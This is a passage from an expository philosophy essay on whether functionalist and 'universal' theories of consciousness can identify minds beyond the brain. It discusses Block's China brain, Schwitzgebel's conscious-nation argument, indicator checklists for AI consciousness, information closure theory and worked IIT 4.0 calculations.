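Few functionalists would accept that the robot is in pain. They can reply that the theory left too much out, since they claim only that some theory of pain yields a correct definition. We could require that F₂ also make the creature protect the injury and give up food to escape, which might exclude the robot but not the octopus. But an engineer could add those behaviours to the robot with a few more bits of memory. Even Putnam's requirements might admit a fairly simple machine, such as a robot that learns by trial and error and receives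 a heavy penalty whenever its sensors detect damage.

We could keep adding detail from human psychology to the definition of pain. Human pain makes people worry about what the injury means, eases when something distracts them, and changes how fast they do other tasks. A definition that included every such detail would exclude the robot, but it would also exclude the octopus and perhaps some people. Whether the robot or the octopus counts as being in pain therefore depends on how much human detail the definition includes, even though nothing about either of them changes.

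### Liberalism and chauvinism

Block calls a theory liberal when it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist when it denies them to things that have them. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism for ignoring what happens between stimulus and response. Functionalists had also made the charge of chauvinism against those who equate pain with a brain state. Block argues that functionalism cannot avoid both faults.

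One way to settle how much detail belongs in the definition is to use what everyone knows about pain, as Lewis did. Block objects that common knowledge covers too little. Wine drinkers recognize the taste of tannin at once, but there is no common knowledge about its typical causes and effects, so a definition based on such knowledge could not distinguish it from other obscure tastes. This kind of definition also works badly for unusual bodies. Block imagines surgeons who remove people's brains for cleaning and keep each brain connected to its body by radio. If an accident destroyed someone's body during the cleaning, the brain could presumably still think and feel, although its mental states would have none of their usual links to behaviour.

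The alternative is to take the definition from scientific psychology. This deals well with the isolated brain, because psychologists can count nerve signals as its inputs and outputs. But the psychology we have is mostly human psychology. Block asks us to suppose that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and find them no stranger than people from another culture. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. They might, for instance, rely heavily on memory where ours rely heavily on computation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians don't really think or enjoy anything, but this follows if human psychology defines mental states.

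A psychology that covered every creature with a mind would solve the problem, and Block agrees it might be possible. Its founders would have to choose which creatures to study before they had a theory to guide them. Block expects their theory would depend somewhat on which organisms they came across first, and that many possible creatures would have no definite mental status.

The same problem arises with inputs and outputs. If functionalists describe them as nerve impulses, they exclude anything without nerves. If they describe outputs as arm and leg movements, they exclude snake-like creatures. They could instead number the inputs and outputs without saying what they are, but then almost anything with enough internal complexity might qualify. Block imagines a rich sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until its financial states are related to one another exactly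 as his own mental states are. Block treats it as settled that this would not give the economy a mind.

Block argues that outputs need not share a physical description, even at an intermediate level. He imagines a burn victim who can communicate only by producing brain waves in Morse code, thinking an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash, so that her brain becomes part of her output device. Functionalists believe that brains and their equivalents can be made of indefinitely many things that share no physical description. If they are right, the same is true of outputs.

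As Block says, this is a burden-of-proof argument, and it also depends on his confidence about particular cases. A functionalist who is unsure whether Bolivia's economy could have a mind can accept more liberalism than Block does, and one who is unsure whether Martians could have minds can accept more chauvinism. But these are the cases in doubt for someone trying to identify minds. The dilemma also shows how a theory meant to avoid neurocentrism can end up neurocentric. Functionalists who describe inputs as nerve impulses have defined their terms for brains, and the obvious correction, describing inputs more abstractly, could count Bolivia's economy as having a mind. Chandaria and colleagues explicitly treat this choice as a question of how fine a description experience depends on. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each uses, from outward behaviour through computation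 to the living organism and its environment.

### From theories to a checklist

Scientific theories of consciousness can be read as proposals about which parts of human functional organization matter for experience in general. Global workspace theorists think broadcasting is what matters, so they would ask whether information about damage reaches the octopus's memory, planning and movement control together.

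For higher-order theorists, the relevant causal role is self-representation. Part of their evidence is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond accurately to objects they say they cannot see. As Kanai and Fujisawa describe this account, one set of processes drives the person's performance and a separate, higher-order set supports conscious report. A higher-order theorist would therefore ask whether the octopus represents its own state of being hurt.

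The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires neither broadcasting nor self-representation. When something appears before the eyes, signals sweep forward through a series of visual areas. Lamme thinks that this sweep can guide quick responses without any experience, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. He described this process in the brain, so his theory is functionalist only if the feedback itself matters and not the tissue in which it occurs. On that reading, an animal with local feedback in its visual system but no global workspace would have experience, which a global workspace theorist would deny.

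In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned theories like these into a checklist for AI systems in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They derived fourteen "indicator properties" from recurrent processing, global workspace, higher-order and other theories, and from work on agency and embodiment. The indicators for a global workspace, for example, are several specialized modules that work in parallel; a limited-capacity workspace that forces the system to select among their contents; broadcast of the selected content to all modules; and attention that depends on the system's current state. Assessors look for the indicators in how a system works, because its human-like reports are poor evidence of consciousness. A system with more indicators is a better candidate for consciousness.

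Butlin, Long and a partly different group published the current form of the method in 2025, in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. They present the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower a person's confidence that a system is conscious, and they allow for new indicators as theories change. What such a method implies about today's language models depends on how one weighs conflicting theories.

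The checklist gives a more plausible result for the damage-sensing robot than the small definition did, because two bits of memory don't make a limited workspace with specialized modules, and the robot has no perceptual feedback. However, using the checklist means accepting a good deal of theory. Chandaria and colleagues note that the indicator studies assume computational functionalism. If experience requires living tissue as well as the right computation, a machine could have every indicator without feeling anything.

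An assessor also has to assume that at least some of the theories are roughly right, and that the features which distinguish conscious from unconscious processing in humans do the same in other systems. The theories were built to explain why a person who is already conscious notices one image and misses another. The features that make this difference might not be enough for consciousness in a system that lacks everything else a person has. An assessor also cannot simply count indicators, because four indicators from global workspace theory are parts of one hypothesis, and someone who is sure that the hypothesis is false should give them very little weight.

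The checklist also faces Block's dilemma, here in the form of the specificity problem. An assessor who looks for "broadcast" must decide what counts as a module and how much a module must be able to do. A loose standard is liberal, while one taken from the human brain is chauvinist.

### Nations and other large collectives

If only causal role matters, people could fill the role. Block first imagines a human-looking body with a hollow head full of tiny men, each of whom follows one line of a table that describes you. For example, when the card on the wall shows G and a certain light comes on, one man presses a button and changes the card to M. No man needs to understand more than his own line, but together they make the body behave as you would.

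Block then replaces the tiny men with the population of China, then about a billion people. Two-way radios connect them to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the card. For an hour, the whole system has the functional organization of a human mind. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system. If there is not, then being in pain cannot just be having the right functional organization.

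Block answers several objections. One is that the system would run far too slowly to hold a conversation. He replies that we might meet intelligent aliens whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography. An hour of operation may also seem too short, but a system's functional organization includes what it would have done with other inputs, so it can have that organization for a moment. Perhaps the most serious objection is that a brain is an equally unlikely place to find feelings. Block agrees, but says we know from our own case that brains can have them. We don't know this about nations, and we can explain the nation's screams and winces by saying that someone designed it to imitate ours.

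Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that Block's simulation would need far more people than he supposed. They calculated that an adequate one would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, according to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987). The figure is so large because Block's table has a separate line for each combination of a total mental state and an input. Even a hundred million on-off switches have about that many possible settings. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a collective of that size. But this objection applies mainly to using one enormous table. If each person imitated a neuron instead, simulating a human brain would take tens of billions of people. Block discusses a version in which a billion little men each simulate one neuron, and he admits that his intuition falters there.

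He would grant the nation memories and beliefs if every psychological theory true of you were also true of it. But he doubts whether it would have experiences, which he thinks psychologists may not be able to capture. To support this, he imagines identical twins, one of whom has had lenses since birth that swap red and green. They grow up normally and are functionally equivalent as adults, yet perhaps grass looks to one as a fire engine looks to the other. Functionalists can reply that the twins' brains might have adapted until things looked the same to both. The example is some evidence that causal role doesn't settle what an experience is like, but it shows less about whether a system whose states have the right causal roles could have no experience at all.

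A functionalist can accept that Block's nation would be conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Schwitzgebel argued that materialists should accept this of a real nation too. Materialists already think that rabbits are conscious, and most would say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel describes aliens whose thinking is spread across detachable limbs that exchange signals, and others with insect colonies in place of brains. If these creatures behaved intelligently enough, it would seem chauvinist to deny them experience because their parts are separate or alive. The United States also has parts that exchange enormous amounts of information, and it responds to threats, pursues goals, stores records and monitors its own condition. Schwitzgebel asks what a rabbit has, and the United States lacks, that a materialist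 has good reason to consider essential to consciousness.

Schwitzgebel's argument differs from Block's because the United States doesn't imitate a human mind. A functionalist with a detailed enough definition can therefore deny that it is conscious. Global workspace theorists, for example, might say that no single, limited workspace links all its parts. But it is hard to find a requirement that excludes the nation and still admits the aliens. The argument also assumes materialism, so some people will take its conclusion as a reason to doubt materialism. It is strongest against functionalists who rely on general features such as self-monitoring and flexible pursuit of goals, because nations have those.

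The simplest way to exclude nations is to rule that no subject can contain another. Putnam included such a rule in his original definition, stipulating that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organization that makes pain possible. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject that feels pain.

Block shows that Putnam's rule against conscious parts is hard to state without excluding people. If a conscious being can have no conscious parts, then a pregnant woman, or a person with a sentient parasite, may not be conscious. Block also offers a counterexample to a narrower rule, which forbids only conscious parts that are crucial to how the whole works. He imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of elementary particles to mimic ordinary matter. You settle in their region and eat food grown there, and after a few years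 your body consists mainly of their ships. Conscious beings are now crucial to everything your brain does, but your neurons work exactly as before, so it is hard to believe that you have stopped feeling pain. Split-brain patients are a more familiar case. Each hemisphere may have the organization of a sentient being, and perhaps each does in the rest of us too, in which case Putnam's rule implies that we don't feel pain.

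François Kammerer replied to Schwitzgebel in 2015 with a narrower rule. Roughly, a whole is not conscious if it has its apparently mental organization only because its conscious members represent the whole in a fairly sophisticated way. American citizens vote, pay taxes and enlist partly because they have the United States in mind. The insects in an alien's head don't think about the alien, and the pilots in Block's story need not think about you. The rule therefore excludes the United States without excluding the alien or you, which is the result most people want.

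But it makes experience depend on what the members are thinking. Two nations could exchange the same messages and act in the same ways, yet only one might be conscious, because its citizens followed local instructions without knowing that they belonged to a nation. It isn't clear why knowing this should prevent the nation from having experiences. Block considered a variation in which the tiny pilots intend to reproduce your functional organization, and thought this made little difference to whether you would have a mind. Rules against nesting also conflict with constitutive panpsychism, which holds that every human subject contains smaller subjects.

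Functionalists can also exclude nations by being more specific about mechanisms. *China brain*, an essay on Block's example, describes Gualtiero Piccinini's proposal that a mental role belongs to a particular kind of physical mechanism, not merely to an abstract pattern of computation. A network of people with radios might reproduce the pattern without the mechanism. The proposal avoids an arbitrary ban on systems with conscious parts, but its supporters must say which features of neural mechanisms matter, or they will exclude Martians as well as nations.

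### Rocks and walls

Some critics argue that a rock could have the same functional organization as Block's nation, without the billion people and extensive planning. Putnam had remarked in 1967 that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, but he thought this harmless because only the right kind of description mattered. By 1988, he had turned against functionalism. *Representation and Reality* argues that every ordinary open system, such as a rock exposed to its surroundings, carries out every program of a certain simple kind.

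Suppose that a program alternates between two states, A and B, for four steps. Meanwhile, a rock passes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, which all differ slightly because its temperature and surroundings keep changing. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone from A to B to A to B, as the program requires. A longer program needs only a longer list of physical states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him had some pattern of molecular movements that matched the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to a thing rather than part of its physical nature.

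If that is right, computational functionalism does not help us determine which systems have which experiences, because every rock would carry out the computations of a person in agony and also those of a person enjoying a meal. Panpsychists can at least deny that a rock is a single subject, or that its experience resembles ours.

David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that the rock does not carry out the program. A program specifies what a system would do in every state and with every input, but Putnam's description records only the rock's actual history. If the rock had been slightly warmer at the start, it would have been in a different physical state, possibly one not on the list, and nothing guarantees that a B-state would have followed. The damage-sensing robot's wiring, by contrast, ensures that the first bit would have stayed off if the casing had not cracked. Block had already said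 in 1978 that a system's functional organization includes what it would have done with different inputs.

Chalmers found that these conditions were not quite enough, because a rock with a reliable internal clock and a dial that can be set to different positions could still satisfy them for any simple program without inputs. He therefore added that a computation's states must have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and that the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A computer's memory cells and neurons can meet this requirement, but the rock's clock cannot, because its single changing state would have to correspond to all the components at once.

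Chalmers's requirement answers the claim about rocks and walls well, and it makes computation depend on how a thing would behave instead of how we choose to label it. It doesn't help with collectives, because Block's citizens would have responded differently to different signals, and the sheik could arrange Bolivia's finances to do the same. It also brings back the question of detail, because we need to know which components a conscious system must have. A universal theory has to describe those components without relying on an observer's judgement.

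### Very small networks

Chalmers's requirement also doesn't exclude tiny systems that really have the right structure. In 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that most theories of consciousness face this problem. They take a theory's conditions for consciousness and design the smallest neural network that satisfies them. If nobody would consider that network conscious, either we are wrong about the network or the theory leaves something out.

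Recurrent processing is the easiest condition to meet, since two neurons that excite each other already have feedback. We could build a simple workspace from a few units that compete to activate a central unit, which sends the winner's signal to all of them. Kanai and Fujisawa make a related point about higher-order theory. If a higher-order representation is any state y that a system computes from a first-order state x (y = f(x)), then each layer of an ordinary neural network represents the one before it. By that standard, even the robot's second memory bit might count as a representation of its first.

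Perhaps a higher-order representation must also include an estimate of uncertainty, since researchers often treat a person's ability to judge how confident she should be as a sign of awareness. But Kanai and Fujisawa observe that the standard operation that turns an image classifier's final outputs into probabilities would arguably provide such an estimate. Most networks used in computer vision would then be conscious.

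Defenders of these theories can reply that they never meant their short summaries as complete definitions. Global workspace theorists have in mind a system with memory, perception and planning, not a small network of five units in a circle. They can add these capacities to the definition, but each addition needs a reason other than the fact that humans have it, or the theory avoids counting the small network as conscious only by becoming chauvinist.

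Functionalists can also accept that consciousness has vague boundaries. Muehlhauser, who assumes functionalism, compares consciousness to life, which has no sharp lower limit. If consciousness is vague in this way, we shouldn't expect to find an exact number of neurons at which experience begins, but we still don't know whether a network of ten neurons is a borderline case or far below the border. A minimum size would settle the matter, but we could only set one using the brains we already believe to be conscious.

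## Universal theories: rules that apply to any physical system

Functionalists who want to exclude a network of ten neurons have to decide how much structure a conscious system needs, and they usually decide by looking at brains. Kanai and Fujisawa want a theory that leaves no such decision to the person applying it. Their model is physics, where Newton showed that the same laws govern the Earth and the heavens. Kanai and Fujisawa think that experience is a natural phenomenon, so the physical conditions that produce it in a person should produce it anywhere, including in a computer or a hurricane. Such a theory is harder to check than Newton's laws, which could be compared with the observed motions of the planets, because nobody can observe whether a hurricane has experience.

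### What a universal theory must provide

A universal theory must yield a result for any fully described dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, which may involve chance. A transition probability matrix can describe such a system. It is a table that gives the probability that each possible state will be followed by itself or by any other state. For a memory cell with the states 0 and 1, the table has four entries. If the cell keeps its value 99 per cent of the time, the two entries for staying the same are 0.99 and the two for flipping are 0.01.

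The description must be at least as detailed as the theory requires. If a theory concerns feedback between neurons, for instance, a record of the brain's average activity is not enough.

Kanai and Fujisawa want the theory to predict two things from this description. The more important is which part of the system is conscious, as opposed to its surroundings, and the other is what the experience is like. For example, a successful theory might predict whether a bat's echolocation feels more like seeing or hearing. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, make this part of the definition of a universal theory, which must determine "whether and in what way" a system is conscious.

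The property that determines whether a system is conscious must also be intrinsic, meaning that the system has it however anyone interprets the system. Feedback is intrinsic in this sense because the wiring determines whether a signal returns to the unit it came from. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) turn this requirement into two tests, which develop Chalmers's reply to the claim that a rock runs every program.

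One test of whether a property could be relevant to experience is to rename the system's variables without changing its dynamics. The property should stay the same, as a triangle's angles do when we swap the x- and y-axes. What a voltage represents fails this test, because we can read the same voltages as a Beethoven symphony or as stock prices.

The other test is to intervene on the system. The property must depend on several variables that constrain one another, and changing one of them must reveal it. A lookup table that only stores the right answers fails. So does a recording, because altering it halfway through doesn't produce what the original mechanism would have done next. Ma and Kanai also consider a bimetallic strip, whose bending doesn't depend on labels and responds reliably to temperature. On a simple description, however, the strip has only one variable, so it fails the intervention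 test. They offer both tests as necessary conditions and do not claim that passing them makes anything conscious.

Someone still has to choose where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. Ma and Kanai accept this, but they point out that such choices can be mistaken, because a bad choice leads to predictions that fail when someone intervenes on the system. That makes the choices more than labels, which is a good answer to the claim that all description is arbitrary. It doesn't guarantee a single verdict, though, because we can successfully describe the same circuit as changing voltages or as logic gates. Ma and Kanai want the system's own dynamics to determine the right level of detail, but they acknowledge that different methods of finding that level can give different results for the same system.

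### How existing theories do

Kanai and Fujisawa judge that IIT meets their standard. The theory identifies which part of a system is conscious and might eventually distinguish vision from hearing, although its quantities are very hard to compute for a real brain.

Global workspace theory isn't yet universal, because it lacks definitions that apply outside brains. Bernard Baars's original version describes a kind of algorithm, so its supporters would have to say when a physical system carries it out. Dehaene's neuronal version needs replacements for its biological terms. However, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, who published a set of criteria for theories of consciousness in 2021, thought that global workspace theory already applied to different kinds of system.

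Higher-order theory fails for a similar reason. Under the loose definition mentioned earlier, any transformation y = f(x) is a higher-order representation of x, so every later layer of a neural network contains one. Kanai and Fujisawa reject this definition because it makes the idea trivial and unintentionally implies a form of panpsychism.

But the definition is precise, and it gives a result for every network without any interpretation. Its results seem wrong, though. So supporters of a universal theory will still rely on prior opinions about which things are conscious to choose among precise definitions, even if nobody needs those opinions to apply the finished theory.

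Kanai and Ma have tried to make functionalism in general more precise. In earlier work, they counted two physical states as the same functional state if both would lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. This definition removes the need for labels, but it also makes a lookup table equivalent to a brain with the same behaviour. Their newer version therefore also includes how the system's internal parts would respond to interventions on one another. A theorist still has to say which parts and interventions matter for experience, so this is a framework for stating a universal theory.

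### Information closure theory

Kanai had already helped develop a universal theory, which Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020) presented in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*. The theory starts from the observation that people are not aware of what their individual neurons are doing. Single neurons are noisy, but summaries of their activity, such as the average firing rate of a group, are much more predictable. Chang and colleagues propose that experience belongs to processes that carry information about their surroundings and whose next state can be predicted from their current state, without further information from those surroundings.

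They measure this with a quantity called non-trivial informational closure:

I(Y′;E) − I(Y′;E|Y)

Y is the system's present state, Y′ is its next state, and E is the present state of its environment. I(Y′;E) is the mutual information between Y′ and E, which is how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. I(Y′;E|Y) is how much knowing E reduces our uncertainty about Y′ when we already know Y. The measure is the information that the environment gives about the system's next state, minus the part that the system's present state doesn't already supply.

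Suppose a fair coin toss permanently sets an environment to 0 or 1, and a one-bit memory holds a copy. The memory's next state always matches the environment, so I(Y′;E) is 1 bit. The memory's present state fully determines its next one, so the environment adds no further information and I(Y′;E|Y) is 0. The memory scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now suppose that the environment takes a fresh random value at every step, and a sensor copies it one step later. The sensor's next state matches the present environment, so I(Y′;E) is again 1 bit. The sensor's present state is a copy of the previous value, which gives no information about the new one, so the environment still supplies the whole bit and the sensor scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An isolated memory unrelated to its environment also scores 0, because the environment gives no information about it.

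The sensor's score shows how Chang and colleagues account for unconscious processing. They think reflexes and blindsight involve little or no experience because outside stimuli drive the relevant circuits from moment to moment.

The memory's score is harder to accept because Chang and colleagues hold that every process with a positive score is conscious and that the score is its level of consciousness. By the measure alone, a label that correctly identifies a jar's contents as either "salt" or "sugar" would have one bit of consciousness.

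The full theory has further conditions. The candidate process must be a coarse-graining of the whole universe, a summary that groups many detailed states together, as a firing rate groups many patterns of electrical pulses. The summary must also satisfy I(Y′;X|Y) = 0, where X is the detailed state of the universe, which *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains as predicting its own next state as well as the underlying details do. Finally, it must be possible to divide the universe into a system and an environment so that the process summarizes the system and has a positive score relative to the environment. Under the theory, a process is conscious if and only if it meets all these conditions, and its state at each moment is what it experiences.

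These conditions don't exclude the memory. In a universe containing only the memory and its constant environment, no further detail could improve a prediction of the memory's next state. A real memory chip might fail the conditions, because heat occasionally flips a bit and the positions of nearby molecules might help to predict when. But people would fail them too. A clap of thunder changes what someone experiences next, and the state of the atmosphere predicts that change better than anything in her present experience. Chang and colleagues mention degrees of closure and suggest that a system might let in the small amount of information needed to correct its picture of the world. A definition that allowed for this would need a tolerance, and one loose enough to include people would probably include a reliable memory chip.

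The score also depends on the probabilities assigned to the starting states, not just on the system's dynamics. The memory scored 1 bit because a fair coin set the environment. If the environment had been certain to be 1, there would have been no uncertainty to reduce, and the memory would have scored 0. The transition matrix is the same in both cases, since nothing ever changes. Two investigators with the same matrix could therefore disagree about the score unless the theory also specified how to assign those probabilities.

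Chang and colleagues point out that the sensor's score also depends on how predictable its environment is. If the input alternates regularly between 0 and 1, the sensor's next reading can be predicted from its present one, and its score rises from 0 to 1 bit although its wiring hasn't changed. They reply that realistic surroundings are rarely so predictable. An intervention would still distinguish the sensor from the memory, because a flipped memory stays flipped while the next input overwrites a flipped sensor. The closure measure doesn't detect this difference because it records correlations. Ma and Kanai's intervention test would exclude both devices, since a single bit has no other variable to constrain. Ma and Kanai mention non-trivial closure as one possible condition among several, each of which needs its own defence, so adding their test would mean giving up the 2020 claim that closure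 is enough.

Information closure theory also conflicts with cosmopsychism, the form of panpsychism in which the universe as a whole is conscious. Under the theory, the universe scores 0 and cannot be conscious because it has no environment. The theory does allow several conscious processes at different scales within one system, but it is unclear how to count them. If two unrelated processes each meet the conditions for consciousness, the pair taken together does too. Chang and colleagues admit that they cannot say whether this makes one subject, two or three, and call this a significant weakness. Kanai and Fujisawa's later statement that the theory could identify the conscious entity therefore seems to overstate what it can do.

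There is also little evidence for the theory. In 2020, the researchers who proposed it knew of only two relevant studies, both of salamander retinas, in which groups of cells carried information about coming stimuli and about their own future activity. The theory associates this kind of pattern with experience, but the findings might equally suggest that the theory would count part of a retina as conscious.

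### Scope, truth and material

A universal theory can be obviously unhelpful. "Nothing is conscious" classifies every system, and applying it requires no interpretation. It also meets the requirement to identify the conscious part of a system and its experience, since there are none to identify. "Everything is conscious" classifies every system too, though its supporters would still have to say what each thing's experience is like. At most one of these theories is true. Kanai and Fujisawa propose universality in addition to other standards, such as falsifiability, so they need not endorse either.

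A panpsychist's theory may also fail to be universal, if it has no rule for combining subjects.

A universal theory also need not treat all materials alike. Kanai and Fujisawa allow that a theory on which only biological neurons produce experience could be universal, provided it gave clear criteria for recognizing neurons in any physical system. Such a theory would still apply to digital computers, but it would imply that none of them is conscious. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, likewise ask whether a theory applies across different kinds of system, without assuming that material is irrelevant. Universality therefore remedies conceptual neurocentrism by requiring theorists to define their terms so that they apply beyond the brain, but it still allows theorists to be neurocentric about material.

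How neutral a universal theory is depends partly on what a "full description" includes. A transition matrix records which states follow which, but not what the system is made of. If a theory can use only the matrix, it must treat a brain and a computer with the same matrix alike, and nobody could apply the neurons-only theory. To allow for that theory, Kanai and Fujisawa need descriptions that also identify materials, or at least the physical processes in them. A theorist who accepts only abstract dynamics has already assumed that material doesn't matter. Kanai and Ma state this assumption explicitly. They conclude that a simulated brain would share a real brain's experience if experience depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organization and the simulation reproduces that organization. They don't claim to have refuted the view that material matters.

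### Whether to look for sufficient conditions

A theory that can classify any system as conscious or not needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for experience. Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, argues that researchers should not yet claim to have sufficient conditions. Wiese was responding to a 2019 proposal by Kanai and colleagues about "information generation", the ability to compress information, hold it briefly and expand it again into a detailed representation. People do something like this when they picture a face they have just seen. Kanai's group was willing to consider that this ability might be sufficient for consciousness even in a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data such as images and reconstructs them.

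Wiese objects that the evidence is too weak and the proposal too general. Some experiments suggest that people can hold information in working memory unconsciously, although researchers dispute this. A system can also generate information in many ways, and perhaps only some of them produce experience. An autoencoder, for instance, cannot act, which may be enough to rule out experience. Wiese also thinks that every current theory probably contains some false assumptions, so whatever the theories have in common is more likely to be true than a new rival theory.

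Wiese therefore recommends a minimal unifying model. Such a model describes a feature that most conscious experiences require and that many existing theories already imply. The description is general enough for researchers to refine later. Wiese thinks information generation could be this feature, at least for experiences with a structure in space and time. The model would leave out the contentless awareness that may occur in dreamless sleep.

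A necessary condition can only help identify minds by ruling systems out. A system that cannot generate information would have no structured experience, while the autoencoder would remain an open case. Agreement between theories is also weaker evidence than it looks. Their supporters mostly studied humans, so what the theories share may be specific to human experience.

Ludwig advises nearly the opposite, that researchers stop looking for necessary conditions and collect many sufficient ones, or markers. Ludwig doubts that any single mechanism underlies experiences as different as smelling petrol and planning a holiday, and nobody could verify that a feature is present in every conscious experience that will ever occur. Habituation, the loss of interest that infants show when they see the same colour repeatedly, could be one such marker if it turns out never to happen unconsciously.

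Sufficiency is just as hard to verify, however, because the claim that a marker never occurs without experience also covers every system that will ever exist. Ludwig avoids such a broad claim by limiting each marker to a range of systems. Habituation, for example, might be a marker only in animals with visual systems like ours. This makes the claim easier to support, but it leaves us without a marker for a slime mould.

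Kanai and Fujisawa concede that theories with a limited range can be useful, for example in predicting whether patients under anaesthesia feel pain. But they think a theory must be universal if it aims to explain how experience is connected with physical systems in general. They also point out that scientists routinely use well-supported theories to draw conclusions about things they cannot observe, such as the composition of the Earth's core.

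A universalist could even accept Ludwig's variety by listing precise markers of consciousness and counting a system as conscious if it has at least one. A complete list would classify every system correctly. Ludwig would deny that such a list is a single theory, and expects it would never be complete, because evolution and engineering keep producing new kinds of system. The universalist can reply that a new kind of system need not require a new condition, just as Newton's laws applied to aircraft before anyone had built one. But this reply assumes that smelling petrol and planning a holiday share some physical condition, and researchers have not agreed on what it is.

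## Integrated information theory, the most developed universal theory

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think that experiences as different as smelling petrol and planning a holiday share a physical condition. To find it, they ask what the two have in common as experiences, and then what a physical system must be like to account for that. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004 and has revised it several times with colleagues. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out version 4.0 and was published in a journal in 2023.

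### From features of experience to physical requirements

The theory begins with the claim that experience exists. Nobody can coherently doubt that her own experience exists, since doubting is an experience. Albantakis and colleagues then propose five features that every conceivable experience must have, which they call axioms. They illustrate them with someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, her bed and her body. Each axiom has a matching requirement for physical systems, called a postulate.

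| Axiom | In the bedroom | Postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The scene exists for the person who has woken up | The system must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | She has this experience and no other | Its present state must pick out a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration | She doesn't see the left side separately from the right | The system must do this as a whole that cannot be reduced to separate parts |
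| Exclusion | She sees what is in front of her, and not the wall behind her head | A definite set of units must do it, with none added or left out |
| Composition | Her body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Groups of units must have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

The postulates all concern causes and effects because IIT holds that to exist physically is to have the power to affect things and be affected by them. IIT does not count space, the flow of time, mood or a sense of self as essential to experience, because we can conceive of experiences without them. Albantakis and colleagues add that people have such experiences in dreams, in meditation and on drugs.

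Critics can object to the axioms or to the step from axioms to postulates. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are mostly sympathetic to the theory but think that the exclusion axiom is not obvious from introspection. A person looking at a wall knows that she sees all of it, but she can't tell by introspection whether a smaller experience of its left half also exists. Albantakis and colleagues call the step to the postulates an inference to a good explanation and do not claim to have deduced them.

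Albantakis and colleagues also hold that the postulates are together sufficient for experience, because experience has no further essential features. This doesn't follow, because those features are identified by introspection, and experience might also depend on something introspection never reveals, such as living tissue. Without the sufficiency claim, satisfying the postulates wouldn't show that an unfamiliar system is conscious, so much of the theory's use in identifying minds depends on that claim.

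### How the theory measures cause and effect

An investigator starts with a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and a transition probability matrix. She must fill in the matrix by intervention, putting the system into each of its possible states and recording how often each state follows. Two on-off units have four joint states, so their matrix has sixteen entries. The theory uses only the matrix, so a neuron and a transistor that follow the same probabilities count as the same kind of unit.

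The next step is to measure how much the system's present state, s, affects its own next state. For any possible effect e, the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* defines the intrinsic effect information as:

p(e | s) × log₂ [p(e | s) ÷ p(e)]

Here p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e, and p(e) is the average probability of e when every starting state is equally likely. The logarithm measures how much s raises the chance of e. Multiplying it by p(e | s) lowers the result if s could easily lead to other states. The system's effect is the state with the highest value. The unit is the ibit, a bit weighted by a probability.

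On the cause side, the value for a possible earlier state c is the probability that s came from c, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of s given c and the average probability of s. The cause and effect calculations both give every starting state equal weight, regardless of how often the system has actually been in each one. Information closure theory has no such rule.

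Integration is a matter of how much the system would lose if someone cut it into parts. To cut a connection, the investigator replaces its signal with random noise. She then recalculates the probability of the effect and compares the two figures:

p(e | s) × log₂ [p(e | s) ÷ p_cut(e | s)]

If the cut makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The loss on the cause side has the same form, and the theory uses the smaller of the two losses. A cut can also be one-way, so that A no longer affects B while B still affects A, because a part that only sends signals or only receives them isn't really part of the whole.

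The investigator tries every way of partitioning the system and selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection. Using the loss per connection prevents large cuts from looking important merely because they sever more connections. The system integrated information, φₛ, is the total loss from the selected cut.

### Two units that copy each other

In the copying pair, two on-off units, A and B, update at the same moment, and each takes on the state the other has just had. If both are on, the next state will certainly be both on. Only one of the four possible starting states leads there, so the average probability of that next state across all four is ¼. The intrinsic effect information is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼), or 2 ibits. The intrinsic cause information is also 2 ibits, since both units can be on now only if both were on before.

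In the one-way chain, B copies A, but a fair coin toss sets A at every step. Suppose again that both are on. At the next step, B will certainly be on and A has a ½ chance of being on, so the state with both on has a probability of ½, against an average of ¼. That gives ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or ½ ibit. At the previous step, A must have been on, but B could have been on or off, which also works out at ½ ibit. So the chain does have some causal power over itself.

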